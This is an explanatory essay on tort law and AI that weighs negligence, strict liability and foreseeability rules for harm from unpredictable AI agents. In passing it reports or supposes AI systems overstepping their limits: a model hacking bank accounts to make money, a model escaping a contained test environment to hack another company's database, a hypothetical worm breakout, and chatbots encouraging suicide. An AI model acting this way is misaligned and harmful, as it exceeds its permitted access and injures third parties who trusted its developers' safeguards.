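# Should less predictable AI be held to a stricter standard of care?

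## The question and the terms it needs

Tort law lets people who suffer an injury sue whoever caused it. The standard of care is the level of caution it requires of anyone whose conduct may injure others. Like drivers and surgeons, developers of artificial intelligence owe care to the people they might injure. Lawyers, philosophers and legislators disagree about whether developers owe more care when their systems are hard to predict. More care could mean longer testing, tighter safeguards or a later release.

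The question arises from the way developers now build AI systems. Programmers specify what traditional software does, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as a vast array of numbers that people largely cannot interpret. Nobody can tell by inspecting those numbers what the system will do in a new setting.

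American courts have begun to hear the first large batch of lawsuits over such models. Several US senators want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In the European Union, a proposed directive on AI liability was never adopted. Incidents with AI agents have since reopened the debate over who should be responsible for harm, including harm during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). By late October 2026, EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

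### Negligence, strict liability and products

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out what an injured person must ordinarily prove:

- Duty: the defendant owed the injured person care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than the law required.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two is direct enough for the law to count it.
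- Damage: the injury is of a kind that the law recognises.

A company owes a duty of care, even without a contract, to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). The kind of damage also matters, because courts readily hear claims for bodily injury and broken property but are much less willing to hear claims for purely financial loss. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. Foreseeability is relevant to duty, breach and causation (Zipursky 2009).

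The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, names three primary factors for deciding how much care is reasonable: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would reduce it (reprinted in H2O's open casebook *Breach of Duty*). The Second Circuit expressed the same three factors as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of a barge, the Anna C, in New York Harbor. The barge broke loose, drifted against a tanker whose propeller punctured its hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether reasonable care required the barge's owner to keep someone on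 board.

Judge Learned Hand answered that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

The product on the right is the expected harm, the probability of an injury multiplied by its size. Hand put no figures into his formula. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that a barge's attendant must be allowed to go ashore at times. He held that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

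Both sides of the inequality are hard to estimate for learned systems. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that B has no clear value when a developer cannot debug a network of billions of parameters line by line, and that P stays a guess until someone collects data on failures. Htin fears that courts will rely on hindsight instead, reasoning from the accident back to the missing precaution. The Restatement's wording offers some protection, because the likelihood that counts is the *foreseeable* one, which a reasonable developer could have estimated at the time.

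Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. One branch covers abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and stay highly risky despite reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from a dynamite blast, and groups frontier AI development with them.

Under product liability, a separate branch of tort law, someone injured by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller without proving carelessness, so the dispute is about the product's condition rather than the seller's conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe American product liability as a mix of strict rules and rules close to negligence, in proportions that vary from state to state. Whether an AI model counts as a "product" is an open question in the United States. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence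 is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers there.

European law has settled that point. According to the European Parliament's summary, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 extends the definition of a product to software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. Under recital 32 of the directive, manufacturers who design products able to develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the damage the behaviour causes. The law firm Pinsent Masons takes this to mean that unpredictability will be no defence. However, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injury to people but not for money the agent loses.

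### Four things called unpredictability

People who call an AI system unpredictable may have any of four different complaints in mind.

One kind of unpredictability is variation between runs, where the same agent, given the same task twice under the same conditions, may succeed once and fail once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a lack of consistency and contrasts it with flight-critical software, which American aviation regulators require to behave deterministically. Language-model agents have built-in randomness, so a customer who submits the same refund request twice may get different answers.

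AI can also be unpredictable in the sense that people can't forecast whether it will succeed at a given task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger can look at a map and decide whether to get in. For another, the passenger can check for fog. Two of the six fail in no pattern that a simple model of bends and fog can detect, so their passengers can't use either to judge whether a trip will go well.

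That paper also points out that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability alone does not make a system good. It adds that predictability depends on who is predicting and with what resources, since a better method may find a pattern that a method using fewer resources misses. For liability, the paper concludes, the question is whether harm was predictable by "any available and conceivable diligent method", regardless of what the designers themselves predicted. Unpredictability therefore depends partly on how hard the developer tried to predict what the system would do.

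Some failure modes have never been seen. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer predicted. People can still describe a failure before anyone has seen it. The same article, from May 2024, includes a hypothetical computer worm that a model writes during testing and that escapes onto the internet. In July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database. Ramakrishnan calls this the first known case of its kind.

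The last is change between versions or settings. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but mishandles "end my plan", or that breaks when a database returns its columns in a different order. Updates also change a system's behaviour over time, so a developer may have excellent test results for a version that customers no longer use. Htin counts this in favour of negligence, which can impose a continuing duty to monitor, whereas a defect test is applied to the product only once.

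These do not always occur together. An agent might always mishandle invoices dated 29 February. Anyone who knew about the fault could forecast it exactly, yet it might take the developer completely by surprise. Another agent might fail at random, at a rate known precisely from billions of past tasks. No one could say which task would go wrong next, but an insurer could price the whole year's losses accurately. A rule that demanded more care for "unpredictable" systems would have to specify which of these two kinds it covers.

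### Two agents with the same expected harm

The insurer's position depends on a distinction between risk and ambiguity. Risk is uncertainty about an outcome whose probability is known, as with the toss of a fair coin. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself, as with a coin that may be bent. More evidence reduces ambiguity but not risk. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will still often be wrong about the next toss.

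A simple example separates the two. Agents A and B each carry out 1,000,000 tasks. Every failure ruins $100,000 worth of goods belonging to someone who has no contract with the developer. (The loss is damage to property because a pure loss of money would run into the courts' reluctance to hear such claims.) Agent A's developer knows that A fails 10 times per million tasks. Agent B's developer knows only that B fails either 1 time or 19 times per million, and that the two rates are equally likely. The expected losses are:

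- Agent A: 10 × $100,000 = $1,000,000
- Agent B: ½ × (1 × $100,000) + ½ × (19 × $100,000) = $1,000,000

Suppose a monitoring tool would stop half of all failures in either agent, preventing $500,000 of expected harm in each. Under the Hand formula, both developers must buy the tool if it costs $400,000, and neither must if it costs $600,000. The formula gives the same result for A and B for this kind of precaution.

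The two developers nevertheless differ in how well they can predict their number of failures. If failures occur independently of one another, A has about a 57% chance of having 8 to 12 failures. For B the chance is about 3%. B will almost certainly do much better or much worse than its average, and its developer cannot predict which. The outcome might depend on whether B meets one untested circumstance that it handles badly.

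The example simplifies reality in two ways. A real developer would seldom know that the two rates were equally likely, and might have no defensible way to assign odds at all, which is a deeper ambiguity than B's. Real failures also differ in how much harm they do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, finds that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. The example assumes equal losses and even odds so that the expected harm is the same for both developers, and any difference in the care they owe has to come from the uncertainty.

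Engineers already tend to favor predictability. Rabanser and colleagues take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power the lesson that it is better to have a system whose failures people can anticipate than one that breaks down less often but in ways nobody expects. If the failures are equally severe, this means accepting more expected harm in exchange for knowing where it will fall. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the weaker claim that the more predictable system is preferable when all else is equal. The weaker claim is enough to prefer A to B, but it doesn't settle whether the law should require B's developer to do anything about the difference.

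### Three ways of being stricter

Proposals to scale care with unpredictability differ in what they would scale.

The mildest version keeps the existing negligence standard. The developer still owes reasonable care, but that takes more work, including more testing, when the developer knows less about the system. B's developer would lose a lawsuit only if it had skipped a test or safeguard that was worth its cost.

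A second proposal would move unpredictable systems from negligence to strict liability. Suppose both developers have taken every precaution that the Hand formula calls for. Under negligence, neither pays for the failures that remain. If strict liability applies only to B, its developer can expect to pay for all of B's remaining harm, while A's developer pays nothing for a system expected to ruin just as many goods. If strict liability applies to both, their expected bills are equal and predictability makes no difference. The proposal therefore treats unpredictable systems differently only if the law distinguishes between the two agents, which requires someone to be able to tell them apart.

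A rule that bars release until the developer shows that the system is safe applies before any harm occurs. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss one version, a licensing regime under which companies would need a regulator's permission before developing or deploying certain systems. If 10 failures per million is acceptable, the rule lets A go on sale and holds B back until someone establishes its true failure rate. Half the time, B fails only once per million, so the rule delays an agent that fails a tenth as often as the one already on sale.

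Only the first of these changes the legal standard of care, because strict liability has no such standard and a bar on release replaces a court's judgment with a regulator's. The approaches can also be combined. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer under which strict liability would ordinarily apply to AI that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe.

### The positions

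Defenders of negligence, including Ramakrishnan, think a general duty of reasonable care is flexible enough to govern systems as varied as these, and that developers who know less about a system can simply be required to test it more. Some would add that a developer should not pay for a failure no reasonable developer would have anticipated. Weil and other advocates of strict liability would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause even when the developers were careful. One moral argument is that exposing people to a danger nobody can estimate wrongs them, whatever the danger's expected size. Supporters of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before harm is scientifically established, would put the burden on the developer before release.

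An opposing view to all of these is that care should depend only on expected harm, so A and B should be held to the same standard. This is consistent with what Perry (2024) describes as the predominant understanding of the Hand formula, that its purpose is to encourage efficient conduct. Ramakrishnan raises a separate problem, arguing that the prospect of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their own systems' risks. On this argument, government bodies or independent experts need the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating those risks properly.

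## Negligence law already asks for more testing when less is known

A defender of the negligence standard can agree that agents A and B carry the same expected harm and still demand more testing from B's developer. Reasonable care includes finding out what a reasonable developer would find out, and testing is a precaution whose benefit must be weighed against its burden. B's developer would learn more from testing, because A's developer already knows A's failure rate. If this is right, legislators don't need to write a special rule for less predictable systems.

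### What a test is worth

Suppose a safeguard costs $1.2 million and stops 90% of failures. As before, each agent carries out a million tasks and each failure ruins $100,000 worth of goods. The table shows the total expected cost (remaining losses plus any spending on the safeguard) at several failure rates.

| Failures per million tasks | Total without the safeguard | Total with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
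| 1 | $0.10 million | $1.21 million |
| 7 | $0.70 million | $1.27 million |
| 10 | $1.00 million | $1.30 million |
| 13 | $1.30 million | $1.33 million |
| 19 | $1.90 million | $1.39 million |

Agent A fails 10 times per million, so the safeguard would cost $1.2 million and prevent $900,000 of harm. The Hand formula therefore doesn't require it. B's developer knows only that B's rate is equally likely to be 1 or 19 per million. Those rates also average 10, so the developer may leave the safeguard out too. Without it, each agent has an expected cost of $1.0 million.

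A perfect test of B would change this. If the test showed a rate of 1, the developer would leave the safeguard out and expect to lose $0.10 million. If it showed a rate of 19, the developer would buy the safeguard, for a total of $1.39 million. The average is

½ × $0.10 million + ½ × $1.39 million = $0.745 million,

which is $255,000 less than the cost of deciding without the test. That saving is the value of information: how much a decision improves, on average, if the developer runs a test first. Expected harm falls much further, from $1.0 million to $145,000, but the developer must also expect to spend $600,000 on the safeguard. Reasonable care would therefore require a perfect test of B at any price below $255,000. The same test of A is worth nothing, because its developer already knows the answer.

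Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less. Suppose B's developer can run 100,000 trial tasks that closely resemble real use, and buys the safeguard if any task fails. If failures are independent, the better version of B has about a 90% chance of finishing the trial without a failure, and the worse version about a 15% chance. The developer will sometimes decide wrongly, but the trial is still worth about $164,000. Skipping the trial would be careless if it cost $100,000 and reasonable if it cost $200,000.

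A test has value only if its result could change the developer's decision. Suppose B's rate is either 7 or 13 failures per million, again with equal odds. The average is still 10, and the developer still doesn't know the true rate. But the $1.2 million safeguard pays for itself only above about 13.3 failures per million, and even at 13 it would prevent only $1.17 million of harm. Because both possible rates are below that threshold, the developer would leave the safeguard out whatever the test showed. A rule that required testing in proportion to uncertainty alone would make this developer pay for a useless test.

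A test can be valuable even when engineers have no technical fix for the problems it finds, because the developer can still prevent harm by delaying or cancelling the release.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) gives the general version of this calculation. In its model, people don't know whether an accident would cause small or large damage. Finding out always lowers the expected total of accident losses and spending on care, because people can adjust their care by any amount to suit what they learn. The safeguard in the example is all or nothing, so some information about B makes no difference.

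### Whether courts count the missing test

American courts have treated testing as part of a manufacturer's care since long before AI. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer must test its product and that its research must be in proportion to the dangers involved. Ramakrishnan quotes similar language from the legislature's findings in California's 2025 law on frontier AI models, which refer to developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects courts to examine how carefully developers designed, tested, deployed and maintained their systems.

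Testing is already an issue in lawsuits over chatbots. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat a Google release by one day. According to the complaint, the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model for dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan notes that several other complaints against OpenAI make similar allegations.

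To win such a case, the injured person must also prove that skipping the test caused the harm. Suppose B's developer skipped a test that was worth its cost. If B's true rate was 1, the test would have led the developer to leave out the safeguard, and the goods would have been ruined anyway. If the true rate was 19, the developer would have added a safeguard that stops nine failures in ten. The developer should therefore be liable only in the second case. Often nobody can say afterwards what the test would have shown. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a breast-implant case, a California appeals court refused to recognise a separate duty to run long-term tests whose outcome was unknown.

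When courts can establish what a test would have shown, liability can be enough to make a developer test. Suppose a perfect test of B costs $100,000. A developer who tests, and buys the safeguard if the rate turns out to be 19, spends $700,000 on average and has met the standard of care. A developer who skips the test has a 50% chance of owing $1.9 million in damages, or $950,000 on average, so testing is cheaper. Skipping the test becomes cheaper if courts consider only whether the developer took care suited to what it actually knew. A developer who didn't test would then owe nothing, while testing and buying the safeguard if needed would still cost $700,000 on average.

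Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed this problem for several versions of negligence. Versions that require or assume the right amount of investigation lead people to investigate and take care to the right degree, while others can produce too much or too little of both. In Shavell's model, strict liability gives the right incentive without any such condition, which counts against the view that negligence is enough. In a second 1992 paper, Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can make people investigate too much, because anyone who meets the standard escapes liability.

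Neither paper allowed for insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle added insurance and risk aversion, and found that a potential injurer may be better off not knowing how dangerous its activity is, under both negligence and strict liability. An uninformed developer can insure against the average danger, whereas one that investigates may discover that its own danger costs more to insure. Insurers can partly counter this by raising premiums after losses.

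### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

The wider case for negligence is that a single model can do many kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan writes about foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. The same model may answer medical questions, write software and act as a sales agent. It can also injure people without being sold, if a company uses it carelessly in-house or fails to protect it from thieves. Even a model that works properly may be dangerous if the company gives it to the wrong customer. A duty of reasonable care covers all of these cases, while product liability fits them poorly because it's built around the sale of defective products.

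This duty can also vary by degree. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. There is no sharp boundary between these abilities, but the expected danger falls from the first to the last, and so does the caution a release requires. Negligence also lets a court weigh a model's public benefits, which Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would suppress.

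Even so, Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop the law in two ways. The first is to recognise a new duty for harms that negligence law does little to remedy. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, for example, the customer would generally have no claim against the developer under existing law, because the loss is purely financial. The new duty would require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. New York's highest court took a comparable step in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). It let a negligent-supervision claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had committed fraud, because the bank knew or should have known of the risk. The proposed duty would apply to predictable and unpredictable agents alike, so it would extend negligence law without creating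 a stricter standard for systems like B.

The second change concerns proof of carelessness, which is the most serious practical objection to relying on negligence.

### Proving carelessness inside a laboratory

A victim can see what the model did, but the company holds the test results, the internal warnings and the reasons for releasing the model. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, and Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behaviour will usually get enough evidence to reach a jury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a claim against a chatbot company. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a ruling on how much testing was reasonable. A victim who expects a long and expensive fight for evidence will settle for less or won't sue.

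A victim also needs someone to explain the documents to a jury, and may find nobody willing to do it. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the independent groups that test models. Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these people still hold shares in those companies and have friends there. The groups also depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models. Academics have their own reasons to avoid offending the industry.

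Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a victim showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find for the victim without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Courts already draw a similar inference under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") for accidents of a kind that ordinarily happen because someone was negligent.

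A malfunction could be defined as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that goes against the developer's specific intentions. Ramakrishnan would also accept leaving the term undefined at first, as American courts once did with "defect" in product law. The main examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or endorse a psychotic user's delusions. On this reasoning, the developer in such cases either missed a serious risk that some available precaution would have revealed, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

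That inference is much weaker for ordinary errors. Agent A is expected to fail ten times per million tasks even if its developer has done everything the Hand formula requires, so a jury can't infer anything about the developer's care from one more failure. A failure by B is more informative. The worse version of B fails 19 times as often as the better one, so a single failure in a randomly chosen task raises the probability that B is the worse version from 50% to 95%. The safeguard would then have been worth buying. But the developer didn't have this evidence before release, so the jury would still need to decide whether the developer had skipped a worthwhile test. A malfunction rule applied to every error would punish developers for bad luck and encourage the reasoning from hindsight that Htin fears. Limiting the rule to egregious behaviour reduces the problem, but many victims of ordinary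 errors would still face the original burden.

Making proof easier might also reduce how much information comes out. Victims who must prove carelessness have a reason to investigate and publicise what a company did, and the bad publicity can deter companies more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback but objects to making people with good claims spend more on litigation for everyone else's benefit. Victims would still have a reason to investigate, because evidence of egregious conduct can bring punitive damages.

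### English law and general-purpose models

In England, victims may first have difficulty showing that the developer owed them a duty. The main guidance, which doesn't bind judges, is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, a legal statement from an expert panel backed by the Ministry of Justice. According to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce released the statement on 7 July 2026 to try to provide some early certainty while few cases have reached the courts.

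According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce says one difficulty with AI is that the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs is unpredictable. But the Taskforce concludes that English judges can adapt existing law to AI, as they have to earlier technologies. Contracts will usually determine who pays, and negligence will provide the main framework where they don't.

The Taskforce says that the developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans, for example, may owe a duty. It may be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would have trouble detecting. But the Taskforce thinks a foundation-model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. This counts against the claim that negligence law already requires more testing when less is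 known. The wider a model's range of uses, the harder it is for the developer to anticipate them all, and under the Taskforce's approach this makes a duty less likely. Much of the responsibility would shift to the companies that build applications on the model or use it in their work.

Autonomy has the opposite effect. The more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes an exception for unforeseeable harm. A general-purpose agent is both versatile and autonomous, so it's hard to predict how an English court would treat its developer.

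English judges have some ways to help victims with proof. According to A&O Shearman, if a developer didn't keep records that would have explained a failure, a court can draw inferences against it or view the victim's evidence more generously. Simulations that rerun a system with different inputs or guardrails may also help show what caused the harm. However, Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* concludes that some of the remaining uncertainties need government intervention.

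### Custom in a young industry

Courts often judge care partly by what others in the same business do. This is a poor guide when the business is a few years old and its members are racing one another. American law doesn't treat custom as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand found tugs unseaworthy for lacking working radios that would have picked up storm warnings, although most tug owners didn't supply them. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) gives an economic reason for looking beyond custom. Finding out whether a precaution is worth its cost is expensive, and any one company may gain too little from the answer to justify the expense. A whole industry of sensible companies can therefore neglect a worthwhile precaution. The problem applies particularly to testing methods, since one laboratory's research into how to test agents would benefit its competitors too.

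Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, took custom more seriously and considered whether courts should treat AI developers like doctors and lawyers, whom they judge by the customary practices of their profession. That standard allows several schools of thought as long as each practitioner is competent. It suits work that requires subjective judgement, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and serves a vital social function. Choi concluded that AI work didn't yet serve such a function, and recommended strict liability for the time being. Under this proposal, as AI became part of ordinary life, courts would move to the malpractice standard for matters on which experts disagree, and to ordinary reasonable care for matters on which they agree.

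The case for strict liability in this scheme depends on AI being new and dispensable. That was easier to argue in early 2024 than it is now, when Ramakrishnan describes foundation models being used as programmers, research assistants and customer-service staff. If Choi's transition has begun, the choice between the two negligence standards greatly affects how much testing the law requires. Suppose every laboratory tests its agents for a week, and a second week would be worth more than it cost. A jury applying ordinary reasonable care could find all of them negligent, but under the malpractice standard each could defend itself by showing that the others test no more than it does. The argument that negligence already requires more testing of B therefore works only if courts apply ordinary care, or if the profession customarily tests more when it knows less.

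Choi sees some prospect of agreement on what ordinary care requires, because there are few commercial developers and they use similar techniques. But according to the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, there is no consensus on how to measure those risks reliably. Choi also thinks a reasonable developer needn't adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice, but the best available test for the newest systems may be research of that kind.

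## Whether an unforeseen failure excuses the developer

A developer accused of carelessness can argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did. If courts accept that argument whenever the exact failure was a surprise, the defence gets easier as systems get less predictable. A developer that knows how often its agent fails could hardly claim to be surprised by another failure, while one with little idea how its agent will behave could claim surprise almost every time. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, warns that the autonomy and ability to learn that make AI agents useful could shield developers from liability in this way.

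Some scholars think existing law excuses developers for failures they could not foresee. Yavar Bathaee, whom Abungu discusses, asked how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee behaviour that the system's own builders could not. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argued that an agent's unforeseeable act often breaks the causal link between a human mistake and the victim's injury.

### Three places where foreseeability matters

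In most American states, judges consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed the victim a duty. If the harm was unforeseeable, the case can end before a jury hears it. The leading decision is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway guard accidentally dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty because she was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, when it decides how far liability extends. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from the duty stage.

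Juries usually decide breach. They ask how likely and how serious the danger would have looked to a reasonable person beforehand. They don't need to find that this person would have foreseen the exact injury. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi gives the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car, but they were equally negligent because they created the same range of dangers.

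Juries also usually decide proximate cause, the requirement that breach and injury be closely enough connected. Here they look at what actually happened to the particular victim. In *Tetro v. Town of Stratford* (1983), a Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". According to Abungu, a claim can fail at this stage if the type of injury, the chain of events or the identity of the victim was too unexpected.

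### The kind of harm or the exact mechanism

Abungu imagines an AI agent that schedules a hospital's operations and wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. Whether the accident was foreseeable depends on how the court describes it. Anyone could have foreseen a scheduling error that delayed urgent treatment, but probably nobody foresaw an unusual interaction between the agent's planning process and the hospital's data.

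British judges have described accidents both broadly and narrowly when deciding whether they were foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with lit paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. The House of Lords held that this was enough. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slipped into a bath of molten chemicals, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The English Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable. But it treated the eruption, which came from a chemical reaction nobody knew about, as a different kind of accident, so the worker lost even though he, like the boy,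 had been burned by a known source of danger.

A description can also be so broad that it makes every accident foreseeable, such as "AI systems sometimes cause harm." The Restatement (Third) of Torts helps in choosing a description because it limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, so he isn't liable for the broken toe. By the same rule, if a developer was careless because its agent might delay urgent patients, the cardiac patient's death is within that risk, whatever went wrong inside the agent.

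The choice of description also affects how much care the Hand formula requires. Suppose a developer is testing an agent that could break out of its test environment by any of 1,000 routes. Each route has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being used, and a breakout would do $10 million of damage. The expected harm from each route is only $100, so a court that considered the routes one at a time would never require a precaution costing more than $100. Together, the routes carry an expected harm of $100,000. If the developer could block them all by disconnecting the test machines from the internet at a cost of $40,000, it would be careless not to. The developer doesn't need to know what the routes are, as long as it has some basis, such as experience with similar agents, for thinking that the chance of a breakout is about 1%.

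A test based on exact mechanisms therefore divides one substantial risk into pieces too small to require any care. The more ways a system can fail, the smaller the pieces become. The narrow test thus favours unpredictable systems, which is a good reason for courts to reject it.

### Abungu's argument from design choices

Abungu reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how engineers work. Engineers decide what to specify in a design and what to leave out, and Abungu, following Andrew Selbst and two co-authors, calls these decisions "abstraction choices". The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. The developer of a learned system leaves out much more. It may choose a large neural network over a decision tree or a set of written rules because the network is more accurate, and so give up the ability to explain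 individual results. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, the developer specifies what to reward and lets the system find its own way to earn the reward. According to Abungu, opacity and unpredictability result from these choices and are not inherent in the technology.

The next argument is that it would be unjust to let developers use unpredictability as a defence if they accepted it in exchange for performance. American courts have sometimes helped victims when a defendant's own conduct made the facts hard to prove. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that California law required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw how they died, partly because there was no lifeguard. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation hadn't caused the deaths.

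Abungu's proposed reform would apply only to personal injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight. When such an injury resulted from misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended), judges would treat it as foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. Victims wouldn't have to trace the injury to a particular design choice. The law on breach and proximate cause would stay the same, so the developer could still show that it had designed, tested and deployed the agent carefully, or that the specific harm was unforeseeable.

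The size of the change would depend on the state. Oregon courts already presume that a duty exists. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume the same but allow policy arguments to defeat the presumption. Abungu would restrict those arguments to extraordinary matters such as national security. The largest change would come in states such as New York, where judges examine the facts of the case before they recognise a duty. The cardiac patient's family might lose there because no reasonable developer could have anticipated that precise scheduling error. Kentucky's courts moved away from such an approach in 2013, mainly because judges had been using it to dismiss too many claims.

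The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to imposing duties regardless of foreseeability. They argue that people can't take precautions against harm they can't anticipate, so liability for it is unlikely to make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that developers can take general precautions, such as using more transparent models. The breakout example supports this reply, because disconnecting the machines works even against routes nobody has thought of.

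### Other ways to adapt the doctrine

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. Herbosch criticises the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and argues that it largely resembles traditional products. Even the difficulty of proving causation has a precedent in medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient. According to Abungu, Herbosch would hold a developer or user liable if a reasonable one would have foreseen the category of harm. Abungu and Herbosch therefore agree that courts should describe an accident by its category of harm, but disagree about whether a new rule is needed to make judges do so.

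Weil, who separately argues for strict liability, would change a different part of negligence law. Abungu reports that Weil regards some AI failures as fairly predictable but sees deep uncertainty about others, such as complex alignment failures and malicious misuse. Weil would therefore have courts interpret foreseeability broadly at the proximate cause stage, so that developers would be liable if the general risk was reasonably foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not.

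Weil's proposal addresses a gap in Abungu's. Under Abungu's rule, the cardiac patient's family would reach the jury, but the developer could still argue there that the chain of events was too strange to count as proximate cause. Abungu acknowledges that the argument about design choices extends to proximate cause, but thinks juries already give both sides a fair chance on that question. That may be optimistic. Van der Merwe and colleagues considered it unclear how courts would decide whether an AI victim's injuries were unforeseeable, and two juries could easily disagree about the same accident. A victim in New York might need both rules, but in Arizona and Wisconsin, where foreseeability no longer affects duty, Abungu's would add little and Weil's could matter a great deal.

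### Whether developers choose unpredictability

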